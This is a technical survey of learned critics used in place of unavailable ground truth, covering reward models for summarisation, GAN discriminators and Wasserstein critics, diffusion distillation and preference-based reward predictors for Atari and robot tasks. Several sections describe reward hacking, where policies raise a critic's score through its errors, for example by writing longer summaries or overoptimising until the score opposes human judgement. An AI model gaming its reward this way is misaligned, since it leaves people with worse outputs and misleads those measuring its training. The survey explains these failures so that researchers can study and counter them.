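# Learned critics as stand-ins for unavailable ground truth in AI training

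## What a learned critic is and why training needs one

A learned critic is a machine-learning model that scores another model's outputs while that model trains. Developers use one when no program can compute the quality they want, called the ground truth, or when obtaining it for every output would cost too much. The critic's score then replaces the ground truth as the training signal. Image generators have trained against critics since 2014, and most large language models now do too.

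Summarising an article is a task of this sort. A good summary gives someone who reads nothing else a faithful idea of the original, and no formula measures that. The usual automatic metric, ROUGE, counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) compared ROUGE with the choices of paid labellers, who picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate human writing. On summaries from the paper's improved model, agreement fell to about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

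People can judge a model's outputs themselves, but slowly. A team at OpenAI that was training models to write summaries used thousands of labeller hours to collect 64,832 comparisons, while a single training run needed scores for a million summaries. So the team trained a second model to predict which summary a labeller would prefer, and used its predictions as the score. This gave about fifteen scores for every human comparison, and another run would need no new comparisons. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate people.

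The model being trained is called the policy, or the generator if it makes images or video. Its proxy score is the number the critic gives, and its true score is the result on the ground truth or on the best independent measure of it. It matters most that the two scores rank outputs in the same order. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true ordering. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score through the critic's errors instead of through better outputs.

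### Discriminators, reward models and AI judges

Learned critics differ mainly in the data they are trained on. A discriminator learns from real and generated examples. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one to estimate the probability that a sample came from the training data rather than the generator. No one has to label the samples by hand, because each sample's origin serves as its label. According to *Generative Models* (2026), modelling the data distribution directly is intractable, whereas telling two sets of samples apart is ordinary supervised classification. The discriminator's score measures only how closely a sample resembles the training data.

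A reward model learns from human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a language model that could already summarise, adding a final layer that outputs a single number. The labels were noisy, since labellers agreed with each other on only 72% of the training comparisons, so even a model that perfectly predicted one labeller's choices would often be wrong about another's.

An AI judge is a language model that receives an output together with instructions or a rubric (a written list of criteria) and returns a score or a verdict. If it has had no special training for judging, its knowledge of quality comes from its general training and the wording of the instructions. Wang and colleagues describe a move from general written principles towards rubrics specific to each question, including in health care and scientific reasoning. Judges are cheaper than human labellers, but a policy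 trained with one is pushed towards a single model's approximation of human values, including that model's biases. Unit tests and programs that compare a final answer with a known one also supply rewards, but they are not learned critics.

"Critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning. The critic in an actor-critic method is a value function, which *Model-based actor-critic* (2020) defines as a prediction of expected total future reward. A learned critic in the sense used here replaces the reward instead of predicting it. Stiennon and colleagues used both in the same run and initialized the value function with the reward model's parameters. The two meanings are also formally linked, since Pfau and Vinyals (2016) showed in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* that adversarial image training is an actor-critic method in which the actor cannot affect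 the reward.

### From comparisons to scores

Labellers supply choices between pairs, and training needs a number for each output. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects them. If the critic scores summary A at r(A) and summary B at r(B), the model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

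where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, this means minimising, on average over all comparisons,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose that A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the critic predicts that a person will choose A with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. In the second case, training corrects the gap between the scores almost three times as strongly. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same figures. Because a score means nothing on its own, Stiennon and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and they used the average score of the human-written summaries.

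The model assumes that each output has one underlying strength. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, consider this unreasonable for labels pooled from many raters, though they use the model anyway, as most of the field does. A group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no three strengths can reproduce that cycle.

### Training against the score

In adversarial image training, the discriminator's score can guide the generator directly because pixels are continuous numbers, so calculus gives the small change to the generator that would raise the score. Words are discrete, so this method does not work for text. Policy-gradient methods instead have the policy produce outputs and the critic score them, then make outputs that scored above some baseline more probable and those below it less probable. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation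 (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much any one update can gain by changing the policy's probabilities.

They did not maximise the critic's score alone. The full reward for a summary y of a post x was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from and β was 0.05. If training has made a particular summary 22,000 times more probable than it was at the start, the logarithm is about 10 and the deduction is 0.5. The summary has to score half a point more to break even. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and the deduction is known as the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw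 in training.

Many recent language models train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The policy produces several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3 have advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Because the group average serves as the baseline, GRPO doesn't need a value function, an extra model that is typically as large as the policy. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls this the "critic model", using "critic" in its older sense. GRPO still needs a source of rewards, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that GRPO runs often draw far more answers per prompt than other methods do.

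Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise in a learned critic's scores. Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02 produce practically the same advantages as 1, 2, 2 and 3, although a gap of 0.01 is probably noise. Wang and colleagues describe image generators overfitting to such negligible differences. Some GRPO training also omits the KL penalty, as *AgentMath* (2025) does for mathematical reasoning to encourage exploration. Omitting it is easier to defend when a program can check the final answer because, unlike a learned critic, such a program does not become less accurate as the policy's outputs change.

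### Why a critic goes stale

Training ties a critic's scores to human judgement only on outputs like those in its training data. The network still returns a score for other outputs, but nothing in its training ensures that the score is accurate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this problem, noting that their reward model had limited capacity and was trained on comparisons from "a relatively narrow distribution of summaries".

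A critic can sometimes judge unfamiliar material well. The same reward model, whose training comparisons all concerned Reddit posts, agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). Optimisation is a worse problem than unfamiliar material because it searches for high-scoring outputs, including those that the critic overrates.

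A reward model can favour longer text even when people prefer a shorter version. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained against this model therefore gains some reward by writing more, whether or not the extra words help. The team's policies learned to write longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over imitation. The labellers also found that these summaries covered the posts better, so not all of this was reward hacking.

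Each policy update makes high-scoring outputs more common, so each new batch lies a little further from the critic's training data. The critic becomes less accurate on the policy's current outputs even though its parameters have not changed, and this loss is called staleness. Early in training, a higher score from the critic usually means a better output. Wang and colleagues describe how the policy later reaches regions where the critic had few examples, and superficial features dominate the score. Stiennon and colleagues found that, with enough optimisation, an early reward model's score became anti-correlated with labellers' preferences.

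### Never, in rounds, or at every step

The obvious remedy is to train the critic again on what the policy now produces. How often developers do so varies enormously.

Many critics are frozen, meaning their parameters stay the same throughout the policy's training. This is simple and needs no further labels, but it leaves the KL penalty and stopping training at the right time as the main protections against the critic going stale as the policy changes. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used a frozen reward model in each of its final runs. For the smaller model, the same reward model scored about 2,000 batches of 512 summaries.

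Others retrain the reward model in rounds. The policy trains for a while, people compare fresh samples from it, the reward model trains on the old and new comparisons, and the policy trains again. Stiennon and colleagues describe their method as this kind of loop, although they say that in practice they kept changing the procedure as labels accumulated.

Adversarial training updates the critic at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated k discriminator updates with one generator update and used k = 1, the setting that requires the least computation. They warned against training the generator for long without updating the discriminator, since the generator could then end up producing only a few different outputs. Alternating updates to both models throughout a run is called co-training.

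The effort needed to get labels explains much of this variation. A generated image is already known to be generated, so a discriminator can have new training data at every step with almost no labeling effort. A reward model needs people to look at the new outputs. An AI judge can label outputs much faster than people can, but its labels carry its errors. Wang and colleagues warn that a critic and a policy that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on shared shortcuts, and frequent updating does not prevent this. The outside evidence has to come from human labels, real data or an independent scorer. In adversarial image training, the real images provide it at every step.

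### The data-processing objection

A more basic doubt about reward models is whether they are needed at all. Everything a reward model learns about human preferences during a run comes from its labels. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about the data's source. Passing the labels through a reward model therefore cannot add information about what people want, and may lose some. Sampling millions of new outputs doesn't help, because the same reward model scores them. It would seem better to skip the critic and train the policy directly on the labeled comparisons.

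Some methods train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate critic. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), replaces the reward r in the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's own log-probabilities, measured relative to the starting model. Swamy and colleagues prove that training through a critic and training directly lead to the same policy if the reward models and policies can express the same set of scoring functions and optimisation is exact.

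In practice, the results differ from what the theorem predicts. Swamy and colleagues trained small open models to summarise Reddit posts, both directly and through a critic, with the same comparisons, starting model and loss function. For the version with a critic, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst of each set. They then used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to compare the results with human-written summaries. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to a 2026 conference, reports that the model with 1.4 billion parameters won 49.7% of comparisons after direct training, and 52.2% after a second pass through the data. Training through the critic won 56.1%. Applying critic training to the directly trained model brought its win rate to 59.3%, with no new human labels.

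They checked several explanations. One was that additional samples, even redundant ones, make the optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result. Another was that reward models benefit from more varied data than policies can use, but the advantage remained when all the comparisons came from a single model's samples. Reward models did generalise better to new outputs than policies used as scorers, but they were also more accurate on familiar outputs, which also needed explaining.

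They answer that judging can be simpler to learn than producing. In computer science, checking a solution is thought to be easier than finding one for many problems. If a fairly simple rule separates good summaries from bad, a network can learn that rule from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn to write good summaries. Reinforcement learning then uses computation, without more labels, to find a policy that does well under the rule. The search covers only policies that are best for some simple rule, whereas direct training has to choose among all policies. The inequality still holds on this account, but it limits the information in the labels and doesn't determine how much of it a learner with limited data will extract.

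Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size as the policy, as one would expect if judging were simpler than writing. The later version also tests cases where judging should be no simpler. With two-word summaries, training through the critic raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. There was no gain when the reward was ROUGE overlap with a reference summary that the models could not see, because judging then required knowing the reference text.

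This evidence comes from only one task, with models of at most 6.9 billion parameters and a language model as the main judge of success. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against its rivals. If they are right, a critic makes better use of the labels it has, but it provides no information about outputs on which those labels have no bearing. A strongly optimised policy is likely to produce such outputs.

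## Discriminators in generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator and the discriminator it trains against. GANs became notorious for training runs that never converged and for generators that made only a few kinds of image. Outdated discriminators explain part of this, although they ought to be a minor problem because developers can update the discriminator at every step with little compute. A discriminator that was too accurate could also stop the generator from improving.

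### The objective and the optimal discriminator

In the design of Goodfellow and colleagues, the generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and returns D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is real. One quantity measures how well the discriminator is doing:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

E averages over real images in the left-hand term and generated images in the right-hand term. Discriminator updates raise V, and generator updates lower it. If D returns 0.9 for a real image and 0.2 for a generated one, the logarithms are −0.11 and −0.22, and V is about −0.33. If D returns 0.5 for every image, V is −1.39. V cannot exceed 0.

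Each round of training draws a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator to raise V. It then draws new random numbers and adjusts the generator to lower V. The left-hand term of V does not involve the generator, so the real images influence the generator only through the discriminator.

Suppose that the generator stays fixed and the discriminator can be any function. If real images have density p_data(x) at a point x and generated images have density p_gen(x), that point contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

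D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)).

The optimal discriminator, D*, gives an image a score of 0.75 where real images are three times as common as generated ones. This score depends on the generator's density, so the correct score for the same image can change when the generator changes. A reward model has a steadier target, since people's opinion of a summary does not depend on what else the policy is writing.

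With the optimal discriminator D*, V equals −log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_gen). JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of two KL divergences, one from each distribution to an equal mixture of both. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap. A generator that trains against D* therefore minimises this divergence. At the minimum, the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, and D* is 0.5 everywhere.

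Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if the discriminator becomes optimal at every step and each update acts directly on the distribution p_gen. In practice, the updates act on a network's parameters. They also wrote that fully optimising the discriminator before each generator update would take too much computation and lead to overfitting on a finite set of images.

### When the discriminator is too good

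Fully training the discriminator before each generator update would have failed even with unlimited computing power. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) noted that the generator's updates got worse as the discriminator got better, and traced this to the geometry of the real and generated data distributions.

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers can reach at most a 100-dimensional surface in that space, and real photographs also seem to occupy a very thin part of it. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over a sizeable area, much as two curves on a sheet of paper usually meet only at isolated points. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that under these conditions a perfect discriminator exists. It returns 1 on practically every real image and 0 on practically every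 generated one, and its output is constant around nearly all of them. If the generator changes an image slightly, the score stays at 0, so the gradient doesn't indicate which change would help. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum of log 2 however close together the surfaces lie.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained DCGAN, a convolutional GAN from 2015, for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images were already very good. Over 4,000 iterations, the gradient available to the generator shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude.

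The form of the loss contributes to the generator's weak training signal. A discriminator usually computes a raw score s and passes it through the sigmoid function σ to get D. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D, so an image that the discriminator rates at 0.001 produces only a thousandth of the largest possible signal. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that this problem occurs early in training, when generated images are easy to spot, so they had the generator maximise log D instead. Its slope is 1 − D, or 0.999 for the same image.

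The substitute loss has its own faults. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that its gradient, at the optimal discriminator, is that of KL(p_gen || p_data) − 2 JSD(p_gen, p_data). The KL term is very large if the generator makes images unlike any real ones, but hardly increases if the generator leaves out whole categories of real images. The negative JSD term pushes the two distributions apart. When they repeated the frozen-generator experiment with this loss, the gradient grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the updates made the images visibly worse. This did not happen when the generator had already converged.

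Developers had to judge how much to train the discriminator, because its gradient pointed the wrong way with too little training and vanished or became erratic with too much.

### The Wasserstein critic

In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) tried to remove this dilemma by changing what the critic measures. In their example, the real data lie on a vertical line and the generated data lie on a parallel line shifted sideways by θ. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except 0, so it does not show whether the generator is getting closer. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance the generated points must move to match the real ones. Here it is |θ|, which falls steadily as the lines approach each other.

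Nobody can compute this distance directly for images, but a theorem expresses it as a maximisation that a network can approximate:

W = max over f of E[f(real)] − E[f(generated)],

where f may be any function whose value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The network that plays the part of f returns an unbounded number instead of a probability. The limit on its slope prevents it from separating the two sets of images with a sudden jump that is flat on either side. If a real point and a generated point lie 3 units apart, the best f falls by 3 between them at a constant rate, and the generator gets a useful gradient the whole way.

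Training this critic further improves the gradient, so Arjovsky and colleagues updated it five times for each generator update. Each critic update used 64 real and 64 generated images. They then clipped every weight in the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01 to limit its slope, a method they called "clearly terrible".

In "Wasserstein GAN" (2017), Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou trained generators on photographs of bedrooms. The critic's estimate of the distance between generated and real images fell as the generated images improved, whereas the corresponding estimate for an ordinary GAN often stayed near log 2 whatever the images looked like. A generator without batch normalisation, a standard stabilising layer, failed under ordinary GAN training but worked under their method. They also saw no mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output, though they judged this by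 looking at samples and did not count the kinds of image.

Clipping also led critics to learn extremely simple functions and ignore much of the structure in the data, according to *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017). The paper replaced clipping with a penalty that pulls the size of the critic's gradient towards 1, and kept the ratio of five critic updates to one generator update.

### A GAN with two parameters

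If the Wasserstein critic were always optimal, the generator could train against it like any other loss. With a fixed number of updates, however, the critic always lags a little. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) introduces the Dirac-GAN, a minimal game in which the effect of this lag is easiest to follow. All the real data sit at 0. The generator has one parameter, t, which is also its only output. The critic has one parameter, c, and scores a point x as c times x.

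We calculated the following numbers ourselves, rather than taking them from the paper, using raw scores and a step size of 0.1. Each generator update adds 0.1c to t, which raises the generated point's score, ct. Each critic update subtracts 0.1t from c, which lowers that score relative to the real score, which is always 0. The updates leave t and c unchanged only when both are 0. We start at t = 1 and c = −1, so the critic correctly scores the generated point below the real data.

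If the critic is frozen, t falls by 0.1 at every step, reaching the target at step 10 and −9 at step 100. The generator is then nine times as far from the data as when it started, but the critic's score has risen from −1 to 9, at the same rate before and after step 10. This is a simple case of overoptimisation, because the critic's slope was right at the start and wrong once the generator had passed the target.

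Updating both parameters at every step does not solve the problem. The new values satisfy

(t + 0.1c)² + (c − 0.1t)² = 1.01(t² + c²),

so the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% a step. After 100 steps it has risen from 2 to about 5.4. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the distance grows for every step size and every starting point other than the equilibrium itself. While t is positive, each critic update makes the slope steeper. By step 8, when t first crosses the target, c has reached about −1.47, so the push on the generator is strongest exactly where it should be zero. The generator overshoots, the critic's slope slowly reverses, and the same thing happens from the other side.

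Taking turns stops the growth, but t and c still circle the equilibrium. The size of the circle depends on K, the number of generator steps for each critic step. For small steps, t²/K + c² stays roughly constant at its starting value of 1/K + 1, so t can reach at most about the square root of 1 + K, when c is 0. The generator starts at t = 1 but reaches about 3 when K = 8 and about 5 when K = 24. Beyond K = 400, the swings grow without limit.

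More frequent critic updates shrink these swings but do not end them. With five critic steps per generator step, t stays within about 1.1 of the target, but the critic's slope swings out to about 2.4. Mescheder and colleagues prove that in this game no ratio of alternating updates makes training settle at a steady rate. A Wasserstein critic with a fixed number of updates also fails to settle, because its ideal slope jumps from −1 to 1 as t crosses zero, and a few small updates are not enough to make that jump.

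In 2017, Heusel and colleagues proposed another remedy, a two-time-scale rule that gives the generator and discriminator different learning rates. Their convergence proof assumes that the best discriminator changes continuously as the generator changes. The Dirac-GAN violates this assumption because, unless t is exactly 0, a steeper slope is always better, so no best discriminator exists. Mescheder and colleagues tried using two learning rates on the Dirac-GAN and found that this did not help, though they thought such a rule might work for Wasserstein critics.

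A penalty on the critic's gradient makes the game converge. In the Dirac-GAN that gradient is c, so the penalty subtracts (γ/2)c² from what the critic maximises, and each update also moves c slightly towards zero. With γ = 1 and simultaneous updates, t is within about 0.01 of the target after 100 steps. Without the penalty, nothing pulls the critic towards a flat score once the generator matches the data, so the critic pushes even a perfect generator away again.

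For images, the gradient is how fast the score changes as the pixels change. Mescheder and colleagues defined two versions of the penalty. R1 penalises the squared gradient on real images, and R2 does the same on generated images. They proved that either one makes a broad class of GANs converge if training starts close enough to the equilibrium. In experiments on ImageNet photos from 1,000 categories and on celebrity portraits of 1024 by 1024 pixels, training without a penalty quickly ended in mode collapse, while training with R1 stayed stable.

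The Dirac-GAN is an extreme case because its data occupy a single point. Earlier work had proved that unpenalised GANs do converge locally when real and generated data spread through the whole space. Mescheder and colleagues argue that photographs are closer to the extreme case, since they fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. They show that adding random noise to the critic's inputs, which spreads the data out, makes the Dirac-GAN converge as well.

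### Mode collapse and discriminator forgetting

A generator of images can produce convincing examples of a few kinds of image and leave out the rest. The formula for the optimal discriminator, D*, shows how this happens. Suppose the real data contain ten equally common digits, and the generator draws only ones, but draws them perfectly. D* is then 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.09, for ones, and 1 for every other digit. If the generator's updates now move all its output to sevens, the next optimal discriminator assigns about 0.09 to sevens and 1 to every other digit, including ones. The next updates therefore favor a return to ones as much as a move to a digit the generator has not yet drawn.

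Between discriminator updates, the score does not reward variety. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to put all its output on the points the discriminator scores highest. Diversity comes only from the discriminator's next update, which lowers the score of whatever has become too common. If that update comes late, the generator has already concentrated on the discriminator's current blind spot, and the update only moves it to another one.

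The discriminator's training also does nothing to preserve what it learned about earlier outputs, because the average over generated images in V covers only what the generator makes now. Once the generator stops making a particular kind of flawed image, p_gen and p_data are both zero for such images, so D* becomes 0/0 and the objective doesn't constrain their score. As training continues, the discriminator can lose the ability to reject the old flaw, a problem known as discriminator forgetting.

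The critic in the Dirac-GAN has one parameter, c. At first it correctly scores x = 1, where the generator starts, below the real data. In the run with simultaneous updates, c turns positive at step 24, while the generator is on the negative side. The critic then scores x = 1 above the real data, and at step 40 the generator is back on the positive side.

A buffer of old samples directly counters forgetting. The developer stores some of the generator's earlier outputs and mixes them into the discriminator's batches as further examples of generated images, so the discriminator still has to learn to reject them. This requires a discriminator that can reject old and new samples at the same time. The Dirac-GAN's critic could not benefit, because a straight line through zero cannot score points on both sides of the real data lower than the real data itself, whereas a critic shaped like −|x| could.

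Gradient penalties help with coverage as well as stability. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) found that discriminators trained with the original loss concentrate on regions where generated and real images lie close together and neglect the rest. Where the gradient vanishes, the generator cannot discover the real images there. The paper's penalty pulls gradients towards zero and encourages them to be similar in size across different regions of the real data.

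### R3GAN, a simplified GAN from 2025

By 2025 most image research had moved to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues argued in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) that GANs' reputation for instability came from poor loss functions, whose faults developers had covered up with tricks. Their model, R3GAN, combines both gradient penalties with a loss from 2018 that scores images in pairs.

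The pairing addresses mode collapse. An ordinary discriminator draws one boundary between real and generated images, and the generator can lower its loss by moving everything it makes just across any part of that boundary. The paired loss depends on D(generated) − D(real), so it compares each generated image with a particular real one, which in effect places a boundary near every real image. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the paired loss has no local minima in which the generator omits part of the data. Huang and colleagues proved that training with this loss still does not always converge without a penalty, but that with either R1 or R2 it converges from nearby starting points.

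They tested the parts separately on Stacked MNIST, images that combine handwritten digits in 1,000 equally common ways. A classifier counted how many combinations each generator produced. With both penalties, the generator trained with the paired loss produced all 1,000, and the one trained with the ordinary loss produced 693. With R1 alone, training diverged early with either loss, and no penalty strength between 0.1 and 100 prevented this for the paired loss.

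R1 alone can fail despite the proof that either penalty is enough, because the proof covers only training that starts near the equilibrium, and a new generator is far from it. R1 limits the critic's gradient on real images. Early in training, generated images are so unlike real ones that this limit has little effect on the critic's gradient on generated images. In the failed runs, that gradient exploded.

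In the same test, the final R3GAN model also covered all 1,000 combinations. The 2015 DCGAN had covered 99, Nvidia's widely used StyleGAN2 had covered 940, and the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty had covered 959. Because the Wasserstein GAN missed 41 combinations, the early impression that Wasserstein critics had eliminated mode collapse needs qualifying.

Most comparisons of image quality use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which passes real and generated images through a classifier trained on ImageNet and compares the statistics of its internal features, with lower scores being better. On face photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.75 and StyleGAN2 scored 3.78. Shorter runs suggest that the improvement came mainly from modern network designs. StyleGAN2 scored 7.52 in these runs, and removing all its special features raised the score to 12.46. The new loss lowered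 it only to 11.65, and modern network designs then lowered it to 7.05. The new loss contributed mainly by making training stable enough for the better networks.

On 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images, R3GAN scored 2.09 with one pass through its network, while the diffusion model EDM scored 2.23 with 79 passes. R3GAN's images were slightly less varied. Its recall, the share of real variety that a model covers, was 0.59, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues had not tested R3GAN on large images or on text-to-image generation.

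StyleGAN-XL, another GAN, has a better FID on these pictures, 1.52, but its discriminator contains a classifier trained on ImageNet. Earlier research had found that such a discriminator can pass on ImageNet features to the generator, which lowers the FID without making the images look better to people. The discriminator and the evaluation then share a bias, so the evaluation no longer measures the true score independently.

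### Discriminators in few-step diffusion models

Diffusion researchers have since adopted discriminators too. Diffusion models are slow because they generate in many steps, so developers use distillation, training a student model to produce in one or a few steps what a teacher model produces in many. Cutting the number of steps sharply can lower quality, and according to *FisherDistill* (2026), adversarial losses further improve the result. The survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) lists such methods for images, super-resolution (adding detail to low-resolution pictures) and one-step video generation.

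The discriminator in these systems is usually a large frozen network with small trainable parts. *NitroFusion2* (2026) uses a pretrained diffusion model as the frozen part and attaches lightweight "heads" that turn its internal features into scores. Only the heads train against the student. They never compare clean images. The method mixes each reference image x, and each student image, with random noise ε according to

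x_t = (1 − t)x + tε,

so at t = 0.5 half of the mixture is noise. Noise makes the two distributions overlap, which is also how Arjovsky and Bottou had proposed to prevent a perfect discriminator in 2017.

Some developers still update the discriminator more often than the generator. *StocBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of systems that change partly at random, trains a one-step student to match a teacher's ten-step prediction while a discriminator compares the student's samples with real data. The discriminator is updated five times for each generator update, the same ratio as in the Wasserstein GAN of 2017. The stated purpose is to keep the discriminator ahead of the generator and to keep its signal stable. An R1 penalty limits the discriminator's gradient, and the distillation loss gives the generator a second target that does not depend on the discriminator.

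The "real" images used to train a discriminator can themselves be generated. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) compares external photographs with images from an eight-step teacher as the real examples for training a two-step generator, and adopts the teacher's images. These may be easier for the student to match because they come from a closely related model, but they tie training less closely to real photographs. The discriminator learns to measure resemblance to the teacher, so it is not trained to penalize faults that the teacher and student share.

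Distillation without a discriminator often relies on the gradient of the log-density, which points from an image towards more probable ones. The diffusion literature calls this gradient the "score", which is different from a critic's score. Score distillation moves the student's images along the difference between the teacher's gradient and the student's own. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) observes that a discriminator implicitly estimates the same difference, and combines the two methods. For the optimal discriminator, log(D*/(1 − D*)) equals log p_data − log p_gen, and the gradient of this expression with respect to the image is that difference when p_data is the reference distribution.

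Other work tries to avoid the discriminator because the old difficulties remain. *Efficient Diffusion Distillation via Embedding Loss* (2026) notes that the generator's loss changes whenever the discriminator does, which breaks the usual assumptions behind convergence proofs, and that gradients become unstable as the discriminator approaches its optimum. *FisherDistill* cites the extra work of balancing the two networks and their losses. It replaces the learned discriminator with a critic computed by formula from the average features of real and generated samples and the spread within each group.

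Developers have also applied adversarial losses to narrower tasks. *GAS* (2025) uses R3GAN's loss to tune how a diffusion model takes its steps. *Accelerating Diffusion Decoders via Multi-Scale Sampling and One-Step Distillation* (2026) combines a discriminator's loss with two others to train a one-step decoder, which turns a compressed representation back into an image.

The benefit does not extend to every task. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) adapted R3GAN to fill gaps in time series, such as sensor readings with missing values, and reports a negative result. The true values were available during training, so the generator's loss already included the exact error on each missing value. A discriminator probably contributes less there than in image generation, where no such error exists.

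## Reward predictors for Atari games and simulated robots

Unlike a discriminator's images, an agent's behaviour does not come with labels, so when a simulated robot attempts a backflip, somebody has to watch and judge the result. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on surprisingly few of these judgements, but found that training often failed if people stopped giving them once it had begun.

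Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks, such as running and balancing a pole. Each task already had a reward that a program could compute, which in Atari was the game score. The researchers hid this reward from the agent (the policy acting in the environment) and used it only to measure results. They could therefore track the true score throughout a run, whereas a team training a summariser needs its labellers for every new measurement.

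To hide the reward from the agent, the researchers covered the part of the screen that shows the score. They also stopped telling the agent when an episode ended, because if episodes end whenever the robot falls over, the agent could learn from this that falling is bad.

In many runs, a program replaced the human labellers. It compared two clips of behaviour and chose the one with more hidden reward. These synthetic labels are free and always agree with that reward, so labelling mistakes can't explain why a critic trained on them goes wrong.

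### Comparing short clips

In Christiano and colleagues' method, the agent acts and updates its policy to earn more reward from the critic, which they call a reward predictor. Meanwhile, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says that the two can't be compared. The predictor trains on these answers as they come in, leaving out the pairs that can't be compared.

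The person judges whole clips, but the agent needs a reward at every moment. Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards within each clip and use the two totals in the Bradley-Terry formula to predict the chance that the person prefers each clip. They also assume that one answer in ten is a random click. If one clip's total is one point higher, this assumption lowers its predicted chance of being preferred from 73% to 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%.

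The reward was the average of three predictors, each trained on a different random resample of the comparisons. A new label should be most useful where the predictors disagree, so the system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the ones with the most disagreement. Disagreement was only a rough guide to usefulness, and in some tasks selecting pairs this way gave worse results than choosing them at random.

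Labelling continued throughout training, but at a decreasing rate. An untrained policy supplied the first quarter of the comparisons on the robot tasks and the first 500 on Atari. On Atari, the predictor later trained on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new behaviour would carry enough weight. Dropping old labels carries a risk similar to discriminator forgetting. *FLoRA* (2025), which presents a method for adapting reward functions to new preferences, warns that overfitting a reward function to part of the state space can cause forgetting and make the policy worse.

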